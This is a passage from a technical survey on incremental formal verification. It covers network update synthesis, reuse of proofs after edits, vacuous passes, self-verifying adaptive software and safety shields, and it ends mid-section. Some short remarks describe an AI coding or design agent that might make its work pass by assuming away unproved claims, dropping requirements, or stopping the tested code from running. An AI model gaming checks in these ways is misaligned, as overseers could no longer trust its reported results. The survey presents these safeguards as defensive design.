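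McClurg and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound, meaning that any sequence it returns leads to the target configuration and every packet satisfies the formula during the update. They also prove that it is complete for careful sequences that update each switch at most once, meaning that it finds such a sequence if one exists.

A change may therefore still be possible after a negative answer. *Toward Synthesis of Network Updates* (Noyes, Warszawski and colleagues, 2014), an earlier account of the project, gives an example with an entry switch and three filtering switches, F1, F2 and F3. The network must let through all traffic from authenticated users but only web traffic from guests. At first, authenticated traffic goes to F1 and F2, and guest traffic goes to F3. The operator wants to reassign F2 to guests.

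If the entry switch changes first, guests' non-web traffic gets through F2 unfiltered. If F2 changes first, it blocks authenticated users. Updating the entry switch twice avoids both problems. The first update moves all authenticated traffic to F1. Once the remaining packets have left, F2 can start filtering, and the second update then sends it guest traffic.

In another example, the operator wants to reverse the direction of traffic around a ring of switches. Whichever switch changes first, its neighbour sends some packets straight back to it. The operator can avoid this by changing the rules for one destination at a time. The tool can search for updates to individual rules as well as whole tables, which makes both examples solvable but gives it many more steps to put in order.

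The guarantees also assume that nothing else changes during the update. Noyes and colleagues point out that this assumption lets them search for a path through the possible configurations instead of solving a game against the environment. If a link fails halfway through the update, the proof no longer covers the remaining steps. The formula also does not limit the total traffic on a link, because it describes the path of one packet at a time, so an update order can satisfy it and still overload a switch. McClurg and colleagues leave both failures and bandwidth limits to future work.

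### How much time the labels save

McClurg and colleagues tested the tool on 261 real network layouts from a collection called the Topology Zoo, and on two kinds of artificial network. They moved traffic between separate old and new paths, because a survey of data-centre operators had found that most updates move traffic or take switches on or off line. The table shows how many times faster the tool found an answer with its own incremental checker than with each alternative, on average:

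| Networks | NuSMV | Same checker, relabelling everything | NetPlumber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology Zoo | 447 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| FatTree | 465 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Small-World | 4,485 | 11.7 | 17.2 |

The middle column best measures the benefit of reusing labels, because the two versions differ only in how much they relabel. NuSMV is a general-purpose model checker that started from scratch each time, so the much larger ratios in the first column also reflect the advantage of a checker built for loop-free networks.

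NetPlumber, another incremental network checker, doesn't return counterexamples, so the tool couldn't use them to skip bad configurations. When McClurg and colleagues gave both checkers the same queries on the Small-World networks, their own was still 2.7 times faster. NetPlumber tracks which packets can reach certain points in the network, while their checker tracks which parts of the formula hold at each state.

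The largest test had about 1,500 switches, of which 1,015 had to change. The slowest searches took 0.85 to 129 seconds, depending on the type of rule. In harder tests, where no order of whole-switch updates worked, the tool took up to 153 seconds to report this. Updating individual rules solved these cases for networks of up to 1,000 switches, but the slowest search took almost 13 minutes. That is acceptable for planned maintenance but too slow for restoring traffic after a failure.

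### A small change can require a large recheck

The savings depend on where the change is. If T3 stops accepting packets, only one switch has changed, but F t becomes false at every state that leads to T3, so the checker has to relabel all of those states.

In Sokolsky and Smolka's experiments, incremental checking was much faster than the original check in one case and slower in another. They checked a scheduler made of up to ten linked processes for deadlock, a state in which the system can do nothing more. With ten processes, the first check took 18.9 seconds. They then removed one transition, which left the scheduler stuck in its starting state, and the incremental check found this in 0.01 seconds. But when they added one transition to the end of a long chain, the algorithm produced a wrong provisional result that spread to the start of the chain. Correcting it meant going through the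 whole chain again, so the incremental check took about 75 percent longer than the original one.

They also proved that if a checker keeps only local information about each state between updates, the size of the change alone can't bound its running time. An approver who sees a one-line change therefore can't assume that rechecking will be quick.

A checker can respond faster if it stores more. Kähler and Wilke (2003) proved in *Program Complexity of Dynamic LTL Model Checking* that, for any fixed LTL formula, a circuit whose number of layers doesn't grow with the size of the system can update the answer after someone adds or removes a transition or changes a state's propositions. Its gates can count how many of their inputs are on. With enough processors working in parallel, the response time would stay roughly constant.

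This doesn't contradict Sokolsky and Smolka's result, because the circuit can use stored information about the whole system. The number of layers measures only parallel time, and the circuit gets wider as the system grows, so the total work can still be large. Because the formula is fixed, the circuit result also doesn't show how the required computation grows with longer formulas.

Kähler and Wilke relied on an earlier method for tracking which states can reach which others. Datta, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015), in *Reachability is in DynFO*, showed that simpler updates without counting gates are enough. They also combined the graph with an automaton to extend the result to paths whose labels match a fixed pattern. Adding or removing one edge of the original graph then changes only a limited number of edges in the combined graph. A violation of a safety rule is such a path, since its labels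 take the automaton to the state *violated*.

Solutions to the games behind reactive controllers are harder to keep up to date. *Dynamic Complexity of Parity Games with Bounded Tree-Width* (Bouyer, Jugé and Markey, 2016) studies parity games, which are two-player games that can express μ-calculus model checking. On arbitrary graphs, updates as simple as those of Datta and colleagues could keep track of the winner only if they also worked for every problem solvable in polynomial time, which is unlikely. For graphs close enough to trees, Bouyer and colleagues found a method that keeps track of both the winner and a winning strategy. The map of a building with few circular routes might be close enough to a tree, but the game would also have to include the cleaner's positions, and the combined graph could be much less like a tree.

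## Reusing proofs after a program or design is edited

McClurg and colleagues' checker can label every state of a network because the model has a manageable number of them. A program with two 32-bit variables has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations of values, so program verifiers usually prove general statements instead, such as "this loop never reads past the end of the list". After an edit, the verifier must determine which of its proofs still hold.

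The problem of reusing proofs after an edit arises in *Learning to Formulate* (Ding and Shang, 2026), where a language-model agent designs AI chips and the software that runs on them. The agent writes templates, each a family of programs together with the conditions under which they are correct. A verifier proves a template once for the whole family, a solver picks the member with the lowest predicted cost, and the agent uses measurements to help decide what to revise. If a proof fails, the verifier returns a counterexample and the agent repairs the template. Ding and Shang tested these parts in separate studies, so their results on rechecking come from replaying recorded revisions.

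One template multiplies large matrices. The program copies small tiles of them from slow memory into a few slots of fast memory, and loads later tiles while it is still computing with earlier ones. It must not overwrite a slot that some thread has yet to read. With S slots and tiles loaded P steps ahead, the condition for safety is

P ≤ S − 2 + β,

where β is 1 if the threads make an extra stop after each tile to wait for one another, and 0 if they don't.

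### Which proofs to keep

The system stores its proofs in a dependency graph whose nodes are definitions, assumptions, statements and checked proofs. After an edit, the verifier rechecks every changed node and every node that depends on one, directly or indirectly. It checks premises before conclusions and keeps all other nodes without rechecking them.

A simplified proof for the matrix program has four steps:

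- A: The program uses three slots, which fit in fast memory.
- B: The tiles supply every product the result needs exactly once.
- C: The program never overwrites a slot before its last read. This depends on A.
- D: The program computes the right result. This depends on B and C.

Suppose the program loads one tile ahead and makes no extra stop, so P = 1 and β = 0. Three slots are just enough. The agent then cuts the slots to two to save memory. The verifier rechecks A, C and D, but not B. A passes because two slots also fit. C fails because P can now be at most 0, and D fails because it relies on C.

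Ding and Shang's theorem on sound reuse gives four conditions under which every kept or newly accepted result really does follow from the revised assumptions:

- The graph has no cycles. Otherwise, two proofs could go on supporting each other after losing all outside support, like the labels of two switches in a forwarding loop.
- The dependency information is complete.
- The verifier rechecks every affected step in its revised form. If it rechecked C with the old number of slots, C would pass.
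- The verifier accepts a step only if it has accepted the step's premises. The inference from B and C to D is still valid after the edit, so a verifier that looked only at the inference would accept D.

The theorem doesn't require proof of the revised assumptions, so an agent could keep C by assuming it. Ding and Shang's system doesn't let the agent turn an unproved statement into an assumption. It also keeps the required result separate from the templates, so the agent can't remove a requirement by leaving it out of a template.

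### A missing dependency

Now suppose the graph has no link from A to C, perhaps because the proof of C reads the number of slots from a configuration file that the software doesn't track. After the same edit, the verifier rechecks only A, which passes. It keeps B, C and D, and reports that the program computes the right result.

A fast thread can now load tile 4 into a slot while a slower thread is still waiting to read tile 2 from it. Ding and Shang's verifier found this fault after they gave the solver a safety condition that was too weak and the solver chose this design. The program multiplied a number from tile 2 of one matrix by a number from tile 4 of the other. An incremental check without that link would never find the error, but full re-verification would, so it is worth running a full check from time to time.

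Software can collect many dependencies automatically. *Assay* (2026) gives each module of a program a fingerprint that covers the module and everything it depends on, and marks a claim as stale when the fingerprint changes. *EA-Graph* (2026), which deals with coding agents that rely on other people's software, adds a third verdict, "unprovable", for when a dependency has changed but the agent can't see the new version.

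Even with complete dependencies, reuse can only reproduce the answer a full check would have given. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) states this limit for a system that reuses test results when code changes. The system guarantees the same results as rerunning all the tests, but those tests may not cover everything the reviewer was worried about.

### How much the graph saved

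Ding and Shang first measured reuse on a matrix program that they refined by hand in five steps, each adding detail. By the fifth step, reusing earlier proofs cut the check from 92 solver queries and 958 milliseconds to 27 queries and 381 milliseconds, making it about 2.5 times faster. At the first step there was nothing to reuse, and the bookkeeping made the check slightly slower.

Reuse saved much less time on the agent's own edits. On seven of its proposals, a full check took 10.74 seconds and a check that reused whole nodes took 10.56. The edits changed a large node that described what the program does, so the verifier had to recheck nearly everything. Ding and Shang also stored the answers to individual solver queries and reused an answer when the formula and its context were identical. This cut the time to 8.56 seconds, a 1.25-fold speed-up over the full check.

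Ding and Shang also replayed the full history of 59 versions, and the two kinds of reuse together saved 13 percent. The verifier proved 45 versions and left 14 unresolved because they used memory in a way it didn't support. It never counts an unresolved version as proved. Ding and Shang had developed query reuse on this same history, so the saving on new projects could be smaller.

Old proofs might also help an agent write new ones. In *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026), an agent completed 14 of 24 trials with access to old proofs and 10 of 24 without them. But one old proof showed how to use a text-matching library, and the gap closed in a follow-up test where the agent had this information in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't show that the proofs themselves helped.

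### Reusing reasons why an error can't happen

Earlier methods reused results without a graph of proof steps. *Incremental Verification Using Trace Abstraction* (Rothenberg, Dietsch and Heizmann, 2018) treats a program as an automaton that reads statements and accepts every sequence that would end in an error. The program is correct if none of these sequences can run. To prove this, the verifier builds more automata, each of which accepts only sequences that are impossible for a particular reason. Together, these automata must cover all the error sequences.

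One of their examples is this program:

```
assume p ≠ 0
while n ≥ 0:
    assert p ≠ 0
    if n = 0: p := 0
    n := n − 1
```

The assertion can't fail, for two reasons. After a test that p ≠ 0, a test that p = 0 can't succeed unless a statement in between changes p. This rules out every error sequence in which the program hasn't set p to 0. After a test that n = 0 and one subtraction from n, n ≥ 0 can't hold unless another statement changes n. This rules out the remaining error sequences, because the loop ends right after the program sets p to 0.

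A revision replaces the first line with "if p = 0: n := −2". Both reasons still hold, because they concern sequences of statements, not the program that contains them. The verifier works out how the new statement fits into the old automata and checks whether they still cover every error sequence. The old automata miss the sequences that enter the loop immediately after n := −2, so the verifier adds a third automaton for those. A forgotten dependency can't leave a false result, because the verifier always checks the coverage of the new program.

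Rothenberg and colleagues used a test set of 4,193 verification tasks from 1,119 revisions of 62 Linux device drivers, of which their tool could read 2,660. Reuse cut the total time for these from 3,048 seconds to 448, not counting the first revision of each driver. On the 1,177 tasks from series in which the tool could read every revision, reuse made verification 3.6 times faster overall. Some series became slower, though the listed examples took less than half a second. Small edits generally gave larger savings, but verification with reuse was still more than 60 times faster in one series whose revisions changed over 90 percent of the lines on average.

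### Checking only what the edit can affect

Difference verification checks an edited program without needing a proof of the old one. The method in Beyer, Jakobs and Lemberger's *Difference Verification with Conditions* (2020) compares the old and new programs side by side from the first statement and marks each place where they differ. The verifier then skips every path that can't lead to a marked place. For example, if a program treats negative and non-negative inputs separately and the edit is in the non-negative branch, the verifier ignores negative inputs.

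Beyer and colleagues prove that this method never skips an execution that is new in the edited program. If the old program was correct and the verifier finds no error in the remaining executions, the edited program is correct too. If nobody verified the old program, the verifier will miss any old error in a skipped branch.

The method saves little if the edit comes at the start of the program, since every execution then passes through it. It also saves less if the program handles inputs in a loop, because the edited branch may have run before a negative input arrives, so the verifier can skip the negative branch only in the first round. The hospital robot's unchanged move into the ward needed rechecking for the same reason.

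The benchmark programs that Beyer and colleagues selected were too tightly connected for the method to work well. They therefore joined pairs of programs into one that runs either half at random, and edited only one half. This gave 10,426 tasks, which are favourable to the method because half of each program is always unaffected. The table shows how many tasks three verifiers solved within 15 minutes each:

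| Verifier | Checking the whole program | Checking only affected executions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | 3,797 | 4,441 |
| CPA-Seq | 3,661 | 3,490 |
| UAutomizer | 1,593 | 1,235 |

Predicate can skip executions directly, and on most tasks it took no longer than a full check. The other two needed a rewritten program that contained only the affected executions. The rewritten programs were full of jumps and deeply nested branches, which sometimes made them harder to verify than the originals.

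### Contracts between functions

A tool can also find many of a program's dependencies from its syntax. The tool in *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (Bianculli, Filieri and colleagues, 2026) parses a program in a subset of C into a tree, in which expressions make up statements and statements make up functions. Each node stores what its code does and any proof tasks that still need information from elsewhere. What a node stores depends only on the nodes below it, so after an edit the tool recomputes the edited part and the nodes between it and the top of the tree.

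In the paper's example, a sorting program has a function that swaps two list elements without checking that the second exists. The correction adds this check. The tool recomputes the swap function and the nodes above it, but it also has to redo the proof of another function that calls the swap.

A contract can prevent this kind of knock-on work. It specifies what a function needs from its caller and what the function guarantees. If an edited function still meets its old contract, the proofs of its callers still hold, just as the rest of a robot's route stays valid when a detour rejoins it in the same product state. The swap function had no contract, so its caller's proof had to depend on its code.

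Bianculli and colleagues' measurements show how much the program's structure matters:

| Program | Full check | Incremental check | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven independent functions with contracts | 1.13 s | 0.05 s | 23 |
| The same, plus a function that calls all seven | 1.19 s | 0.22 s | 5.4 |
| Avionics software without contracts | 14.1 s | 11.1 s | 1.27 |
| Search tree without contracts, two often-used functions merged | 2,416 s | 1,612 s | 1.5 |
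| Search tree without contracts, one function rewritten | 2,249 s | 90 s | 25 |

The first three rows are averages over many small edits. Even among the seven independent functions, the speed-up ranged from 1.4 times for edits to the function that took most of the verification time to 141 times for edits to a simple function.

### When adding a constraint is safe

Some edits need almost no rechecking. By a corollary to Ding and Shang's theorem, the old proof still covers a template if the new constraints imply the old ones:

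C_new ⇒ C_old.

The old proof still applies if the allowed inputs, the required result, the program's meaning and the assumptions about its environment all stay the same. Every design that satisfies the new constraints was already in the family that the proof covered.

However, the new family might be empty. If an agent requires the matrix program to use one slot and make no extra stop, P would have to be at most −1, which is impossible. Every design in the template is still correct, but only because there aren't any. Ding and Shang therefore require a separate proof that at least one design remains for every case the template is meant to cover. A constraint can also exclude good designs. Always requiring the extra stop is safe, but it raised the predicted running time by 1.34 percent in one of their tests.

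Removing moves from a running system is riskier than removing designs from a family, which is the case the corollary covers. If a manager bans the hospital robot from a corridor, every journey it can still make is one it could make before, so any proof that it never does something still holds. But the ban might leave the robot in a room with no permitted exit, where it would stop, which it never did before, and fail to deliver the medicine.

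Ding and Shang's proofs include a progress condition, under which a system that hasn't finished can always take another step. This rules out deadlock. Their checker found three deadlocks among 78 variants of their designs. The progress condition doesn't ensure that every waiting request is eventually served, because the system could keep serving others. Ensuring this requires a further assumption, such as that the chip grants every request within a fixed number of cycles.

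### Rules that hold because nothing happens

A rule can also pass because the situation it covers no longer arises. Take the rule that every request is eventually followed by a grant:

G(request → F grant).

A rule that every order leads to a delivery passes vacuously when there are no orders. If an edit stopped a hospital's wards from sending orders, the rule would still pass, though no patient would get any medicine. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) reports IBM's observation that about 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in their first runs.

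To test for vacuity, a model checker can replace part of the formula and check the new version. Replacing "F grant" with "false" gives G(request → false), which means there is never a request. If this also passes, the original rule passed vacuously. *LASA* (2025), which uses language models to write security rules for chips, states that such tests take at most about the time for one ordinary check multiplied by the length of the formula.

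A vacuous pass isn't always a problem. Banning the robot from the waste room makes the washing rule vacuous, but it also makes the wards safer. To help a person judge whether a vacuous pass matters, the checker can look for what *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* calls an interesting witness, such as a run with a request that is later granted. It has to look again after each edit that removes behaviour, because the edit may have removed the old witness.

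Commercial model checkers now test for vacuity as standard. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that most AI agents have no equivalent check, and that their work usually has to pass a handwritten command or set of tests. An agent's edit could pass only because it stopped the relevant code from running.

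## Self-adaptive software that verifies its own reconfigurations

An underwater vehicle that loses a sensor during a mission may be out of contact with its operators, so its own software has to choose a new configuration, check it and continue the mission. A programmer who edits a program, by contrast, can wait for the verifier's report before anyone runs the new version.

*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents ENTRUST, a method for building self-adaptive software that verifies its own reconfigurations. The software also updates its assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is fit for a particular use in a particular environment. It does so because an argument about one configuration goes out of date as soon as the software switches to another. Engineers already write assurance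 cases for nuclear plants, medical devices and air traffic control.

### Three sensors and four requirements

The vehicle surveys the ocean with three sensors that all measure the same thing, such as salinity. Its software can switch each sensor on or off and choose the vehicle's speed. It has four requirements:

- R1: Take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements for every 10 metres travelled.
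- R2: Use no more than 120 joules on the sensors for every 10 metres.
- R3: If several configurations meet R1 and R2, use the one with the lowest cost, w₁E + w₂/sp. Here E is the energy the sensors use over 10 metres, sp is the speed, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set the importance of saving energy and finishing early.
- R4: If the software finds no suitable configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor's measurement rate, stop the vehicle.

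The controller works in a loop. It monitors the sensors, analyses whether the requirements still hold, plans a reconfiguration if they don't, and executes the plan.

The analysis uses probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability of an event, or the average value of some quantity, in a model whose transitions have probabilities or rates. An ordinary model checker could determine whether the vehicle can ever take an inaccurate measurement, while PRISM, the probabilistic model checker in ENTRUST, can calculate how many accurate measurements the vehicle takes on average.

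In the model, sensor i takes rᵢ measurements per second, and each one is accurate with probability pᵢ, which depends on the vehicle's speed. The vehicle needs 10/sp seconds to travel 10 metres, so the average number of accurate measurements over that distance is roughly

(10/sp) · (x₁r₁p₁ + x₂r₂p₂ + x₃r₃p₃),

where xᵢ is 1 if sensor i is on and 0 if it is off. R1 requires this average to be at least 20.

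### From a slow sensor to a new configuration

In the main example, the vehicle is travelling at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on, each taking four measurements per second. Sensor 3 then slows to one per second. The vehicle covers 10 metres in about 3.6 seconds, so the total number of measurements over that distance falls from about 29 to about 18. Even if all 18 were accurate, the vehicle would violate R1.

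The controller puts the new rate into the model and checks 147 configurations, which combine 21 speeds from 1 to 5 metres per second with the seven sensor sets that have at least one sensor on. It discards those that violate R1 or R2 and calculates the cost of the rest, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 200. For each set of sensors, both parts of the cost fall as the speed rises, so the configuration with the lowest cost is the fastest one that still takes enough accurate measurements.

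The controller chooses sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second. Sensor 1 uses more energy per measurement than sensor 3, but it takes five measurements per second. Together, the two sensors take about 28 measurements over 10 metres, which use about 77 joules. The controller switches sensor 1 on, switches sensor 3 off and then raises the speed.

If no configuration had met the requirements, or if the analysis had taken more than two seconds, the controller would have set the speed to zero and waited for the sensors to recover or for instructions from an operator. At 5 metres per second, the fastest speed the controller considers, the vehicle could travel 10 metres within that time limit.

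### What people can approve in advance

Most of the ingredients of this decision are in place before the vehicle enters the water:

| | Before the mission | During the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | R1 to R4 and the cost weights | No change |
| Sensor model | Structure, energy use and accuracy at each speed | Current measurement rates |
| Configurations | The 147 options | The option in use |
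| Controller | The four steps of the loop and the proof of R4 | A plan for each change |
| Assurance case | A template, with evidence for R4 | Evidence for R1 to R3 |

R4 doesn't depend on the sensors' current rates, so engineers can prove it in advance with UPPAAL, a model checker for systems with clocks. They also prove nine general properties of the controller, for example that it never deadlocks and eventually carries out every plan it makes. The vehicle runs the verified controller models directly, which avoids a translation into ordinary code that could introduce errors. Calinescu and colleagues tested the software that runs these models but didn't prove it correct.

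The template's main claim is that the vehicle satisfies its requirements at all times. Two claims support it: the current configuration satisfies the requirements, and the controller will respond correctly to changes. The template has an empty slot under R1 for PRISM's result. After sensor 3 slows down, the controller fills the slot with the result for the new configuration and stores this version of the case. An auditor can later find out why the vehicle changed its configuration, and in a supervised system an operator can read the new case before approving a major change.

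Someone who approves this system before the mission approves the method for choosing configurations, but doesn't know which ones the controller will use. They should therefore look closely at the weights, as with the shopping robot whose user listed acceptable compromises in advance. A high w₂ would favour finishing quickly, even if the vehicle returned with little energy left.

### Two seconds to decide

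Calinescu and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated vehicle whose sensors slowed down and recovered over 2,100 seconds. When sensors 2 and 3 both slowed down, the controller used sensor 1 alone and reduced the vehicle's speed to 2.1 metres per second. A vehicle that kept its original configuration would have taken only seven accurate measurements per 10 metres during this period. In another 120 experiments, with three to six sensors and random weights and energy consumption, the controller always used a configuration that met R1 to R3 whenever one existed, and otherwise stopped the vehicle.

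They also built a currency-trading system that chooses between two providers for each of six services, which gives 64 configurations. At least 90 percent of its runs must succeed, and the services must respond within five seconds in total. If the controller finds no suitable configuration within two seconds, the system skips the step that places orders, so it never trades on stale data.

Proving the controller's general properties before deployment typically took several minutes per property and never more than 12. During operation, checking all the configurations took less than 1.5 seconds for the vehicle and less than two seconds for the trading system. This only just fits within the two-second limit, and the time grows exponentially with the number of sensors or providers.

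A vehicle with six sensors has 63 combinations of active sensors and 1,323 configurations. If each check took 10 milliseconds, the upper limit for the three-sensor vehicle, checking them all would take about 13 seconds. The fallback would still work, but the vehicle would have to stop after every fault. Calinescu and colleagues consider the current version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. In earlier work on a similar vehicle, storing recent results and checking likely configurations in advance often made choosing a configuration more than ten times faster.

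### Rechecking one component at a time

ENTRUST checks each candidate configuration as a whole. *An Incremental Verification Framework for Component-Based Software Systems* (Johnson, Calinescu and Kikuchi, 2013) rechecks only the components that a change can affect. It uses assume-guarantee reasoning, in which the result of verifying one component becomes an assumption when verifying the next.

Suppose a hospital database runs on a server. The first check proves that the server stays up all year with probability at least 0.99. The second check shows that the database software works with probability 0.95 as long as the server is up. Together, these results mean the database is available all year with probability at least 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94.

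In general, let m₁ and m₂ be the models of the two components, A the property of the first and G the property that matters to the user. The rule has two premises:

- m₁ satisfies A with probability at least v₁.
- If A holds with probability at least v₁, m₂ satisfies G with probability at least v₂.

The combined system therefore satisfies G with probability at least v₂. The checker never has to build the full combined model, whose size could be the product of the sizes of m₁ and m₂.

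If the hospital buys a server with a probability of 0.995, the old assumption of 0.99 still holds, so the database result doesn't need another check. If the new server's probability is only 0.98, the second check has to run again, and the guarantee for the database falls to about 0.93. Similarly, the hospital robot could reuse the rest of its route if it rejoined the route with at least as much charge as before.

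Johnson and colleagues' tool, INVEST, applies this to a hierarchy of components. It starts at the changed component and works upward, stopping when it finds a component that is at least as reliable as before. Each server can appear only once in the hierarchy, so engineers have to model programs that share a server as one component.

The main example is an online service whose web and application programs run on servers A and B, with copies of its database on C and D. The whole service survives the period under study with probability 0.9975. When server A fails, INVEST rechecks only the web and application function and then the whole service. The function's survival probability falls from 0.99999 to 0.9949, and the service's falls to 0.9924.

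An administrator then adds a third copy of the database on a new server. INVEST checks the new server, the new copy and the database function, whose probability rises from 0.9975 to 0.9999. Since this is an improvement, INVEST stops there and keeps 0.9924 as its figure for the service, although the true value is now about 0.995. This underestimate is harmless if the service already met its target, but otherwise the administrator would have to check the whole service to find out whether the extra copy solved the problem.

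In one experiment, Johnson and colleagues made a server less reliable by removing part of its disk storage, and repeated this with up to 20 extra copies of the programs. INVEST always finished in under half a second, while the time to recheck every component separately grew rapidly with the size of the system. When a server became more reliable instead, INVEST took at most 60 milliseconds. Calinescu and colleagues list incremental checking among the ways to make ENTRUST suitable for larger systems.

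### Valid if the model is right

Calinescu and colleagues conclude that their experiments provide strong evidence that ENTRUST generates valid assurance cases. Each reconfiguration comes with new evidence, but the case is valid only if the requirements, vehicle and model match what the engineers assumed before the mission.

Calinescu and colleagues explicitly assume that the requirements are correct, that the vehicle obeys the controller's commands, and that the time taken to change configuration causes no problems. In computer networks, configuration changes can fail even when the old and new configurations are both safe. The researchers themselves judged the assurance cases, using criteria from safety standards, and had not yet tested the method in the real world or collected the evidence a regulator would need.

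The sensor model is harder to rely on. In the example, the monitor responds only to changes in measurement rate. If algae grow over sensor 2 and make its readings less accurate, but it still takes four per second, the controller won't start a new analysis. If a fault in another sensor does trigger one, PRISM will use the old accuracy figures for sensor 2. Because the decision and the evidence for it come from the same model, the controller may then choose a configuration that violates R1 and add PRISM's result to the case as evidence that R1 holds.

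The formula that PRISM checks for R1 also differs from the English requirement, which covers every 10 metres, because the formula covers only the average number of measurements per 10 metres. R3 favours the fastest acceptable speed, which tends to push that average down towards 20. The number of measurements varies at random, so a vehicle that averages exactly 20 would take fewer than 20 on nearly half of its 10-metre stretches. This may not matter for an ocean survey, but an average would be a poor way to limit the dose from a drug pump.

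### Assurance cases that respond to new evidence

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes attaching monitors to the claims in an assurance case for a nuclear inspection robot. If a monitor detected a broken assumption, or confidence in a claim fell below a threshold such as 0.95, the software would reopen the claim for someone to recheck. So far, Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the pre-deployment part, which reruns PRISM and regenerates the argument whenever an engineer edits the formal properties.

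Regenerating the argument doesn't correct mistakes in the formulas. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one property as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its caution mode. The formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 ∧ sw = 1)],

where rad = 1 stands for warning-level radiation and sw = 1 for caution mode. It requires only that, with probability 1, both are true at the same time at some point. A robot that ignored the first warning and responded to the second could satisfy it. A separate check with another tool requires the right speed command after every radiation reading, so the mistake may do no harm here.

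Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, calculate how far confidence in a claim should rise or fall. They divide it into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After r observations that support the claim and s that count against it, these are

r/(r + s + 2), s/(r + s + 2) and 2/(r + s + 2).

Herd and colleagues use the example of a car's software for detecting traffic cones. It found 2,334 cones in testing and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956 that it performs well enough. In a driving simulator, a monitor examines camera frames in groups of ten and counts a frame as bad if the software misses at least half of the cones within range. Adding a group with two bad frames to the test results would lower belief by less than 0.001. They therefore add an immediate penalty that moves some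 belief to disbelief, and belief recovers slowly as good frames accumulate.

The monitor counts the cones the software has missed using their true positions from the simulator, which a real car wouldn't have. The method also treats successive groups of frames as independent, although a single badly placed cone could spoil several groups in a row. A fall in confidence could prompt operators to intervene, but it doesn't establish that any other configuration would be safe. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports preliminary results for a method that addresses this problem by extending the probabilistic model during operation to cover unexpected situations and then verifying the system's new behaviour.

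Some robot designs make verification a separate step in the control loop. *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) describes RoboSAPIENS, a European project that adds a "legitimate" phase, in which software checks a proposed adaptation against the safety requirements before the robot applies it. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, propose updating the assurance case at such a step. Their software runs the checks, replaces the old evidence with the new results, and records both passes and failures.

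In their case studies, updating the case took about a tenth of a second or less, but the checks took much longer. For a robot that delivers mail to eight offices, one requirement needed eight PRISM checks of about 40 seconds each, far too slow for a two-second limit like the underwater vehicle's. If a requirement changes, an engineer needs 5 to 10 minutes to restate it in a structured form. Yan and colleagues also assume an engineer will review the case before it goes to a certification authority.

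The mail robot passed all eight checks, each of which required the probability of running out of power at a particular office to be below 0.5. A robot that was certain to run out of power somewhere could also pass, for instance if it had a one-in-eight chance of doing so at each office. The software would correctly record eight passes, and the reviewer would have to notice how little they support the case's top-level claim that the robot will deliver the mail.

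## Shields that block or replace unsafe actions

Most of the methods so far check a repaired plan before anyone carries it out. This can take too long. The mail robot's checks, for example, take 40 seconds, which would be too slow for a vehicle with two seconds to decide. In such cases, an operator can leave the repaired plan unchecked and use a shield, which compares each action the executor proposes with the safety rules before it is carried out, and blocks or replaces any action that would lead to a violation. The slow computation happens once, before the mission, and the result applies to any plan the executor produces later.

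Someone who relies on a shield approves the rules and a model of the surroundings, and never sees the repair.

### A safe move into a trap

Suppose the hospital puts an airlock between the corridor and the ward. Fire regulations forbid the robot from stopping in the airlock, so it has to leave on its next move. Staff sometimes lock the corridor door behind it. The washing rule still applies, so if the robot has been through the waste room, it must wash before it enters the ward.

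A contaminated robot in the corridor is about to enter the airlock. This move breaks neither rule, so a monitor that checks only the next move would allow it. If someone then locks the corridor door, the robot can only enter the ward contaminated or stay in the airlock, and both break a rule. To prevent a violation, the monitor would have had to block the move into the airlock.

### Computing the safe states

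Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues introduced this kind of shield in 2015, in *Shield Synthesis*. In 2018, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the idea to software that learns by trial and error, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. The construction uses a game against the environment, as reactive synthesis does, but it keeps every safe move instead of picking one winning strategy:

1. Turn the safety rules into an automaton that enters the state *violated* on any bad prefix.
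2. Model the surroundings, including everything they might do in response to the robot. The model needs only the details that matter for safety.
3. Combine the two into a game on product states.
4. Compute the states from which the robot can stay out of *violated* forever, whatever the environment does.
5. In each of these states, allow exactly the moves that keep the robot among them.

Step 4 is a greatest fixed point. Let Z₀ be the set of all product states except *violated*, and let Pre(X) again be the set of states from which the robot can move into X on its next step, whatever the environment does. The computer repeats

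Zₖ₊₁ = Zₖ ∩ Pre(Zₖ)

until the set stops shrinking.

In the hospital, Z₀ has seven states. The robot can be clean or contaminated in the corridor and in the airlock. It is always contaminated in the waste room, and always clean at the washing station and in the ward. The first pass removes (airlock, contaminated), because with the corridor door locked no move leads to a state in the set. The other six states stay, because a clean robot in the airlock can go into the ward and a robot anywhere else can wait. The second pass removes nothing, so there are six safe states.

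The shield is then a lookup table. These are some of its rows:

| State | Moves the robot could make | Moves the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor, clean | wait, waste room, washing station, airlock | all four |
| Corridor, contaminated | wait, waste room, washing station, airlock | wait, waste room, washing station |
| Airlock, clean, corridor door open | wait, corridor, ward | corridor, ward |
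| Airlock, clean, corridor door locked | wait, ward | ward |

The calculation covers as many moves ahead as necessary. If a lift from the basement carried the robot straight into the airlock, the second pass would remove (lift, contaminated). The shield would then keep a contaminated robot out of the lift, two moves before it could break a rule.

### Offering safe choices or correcting unsafe ones

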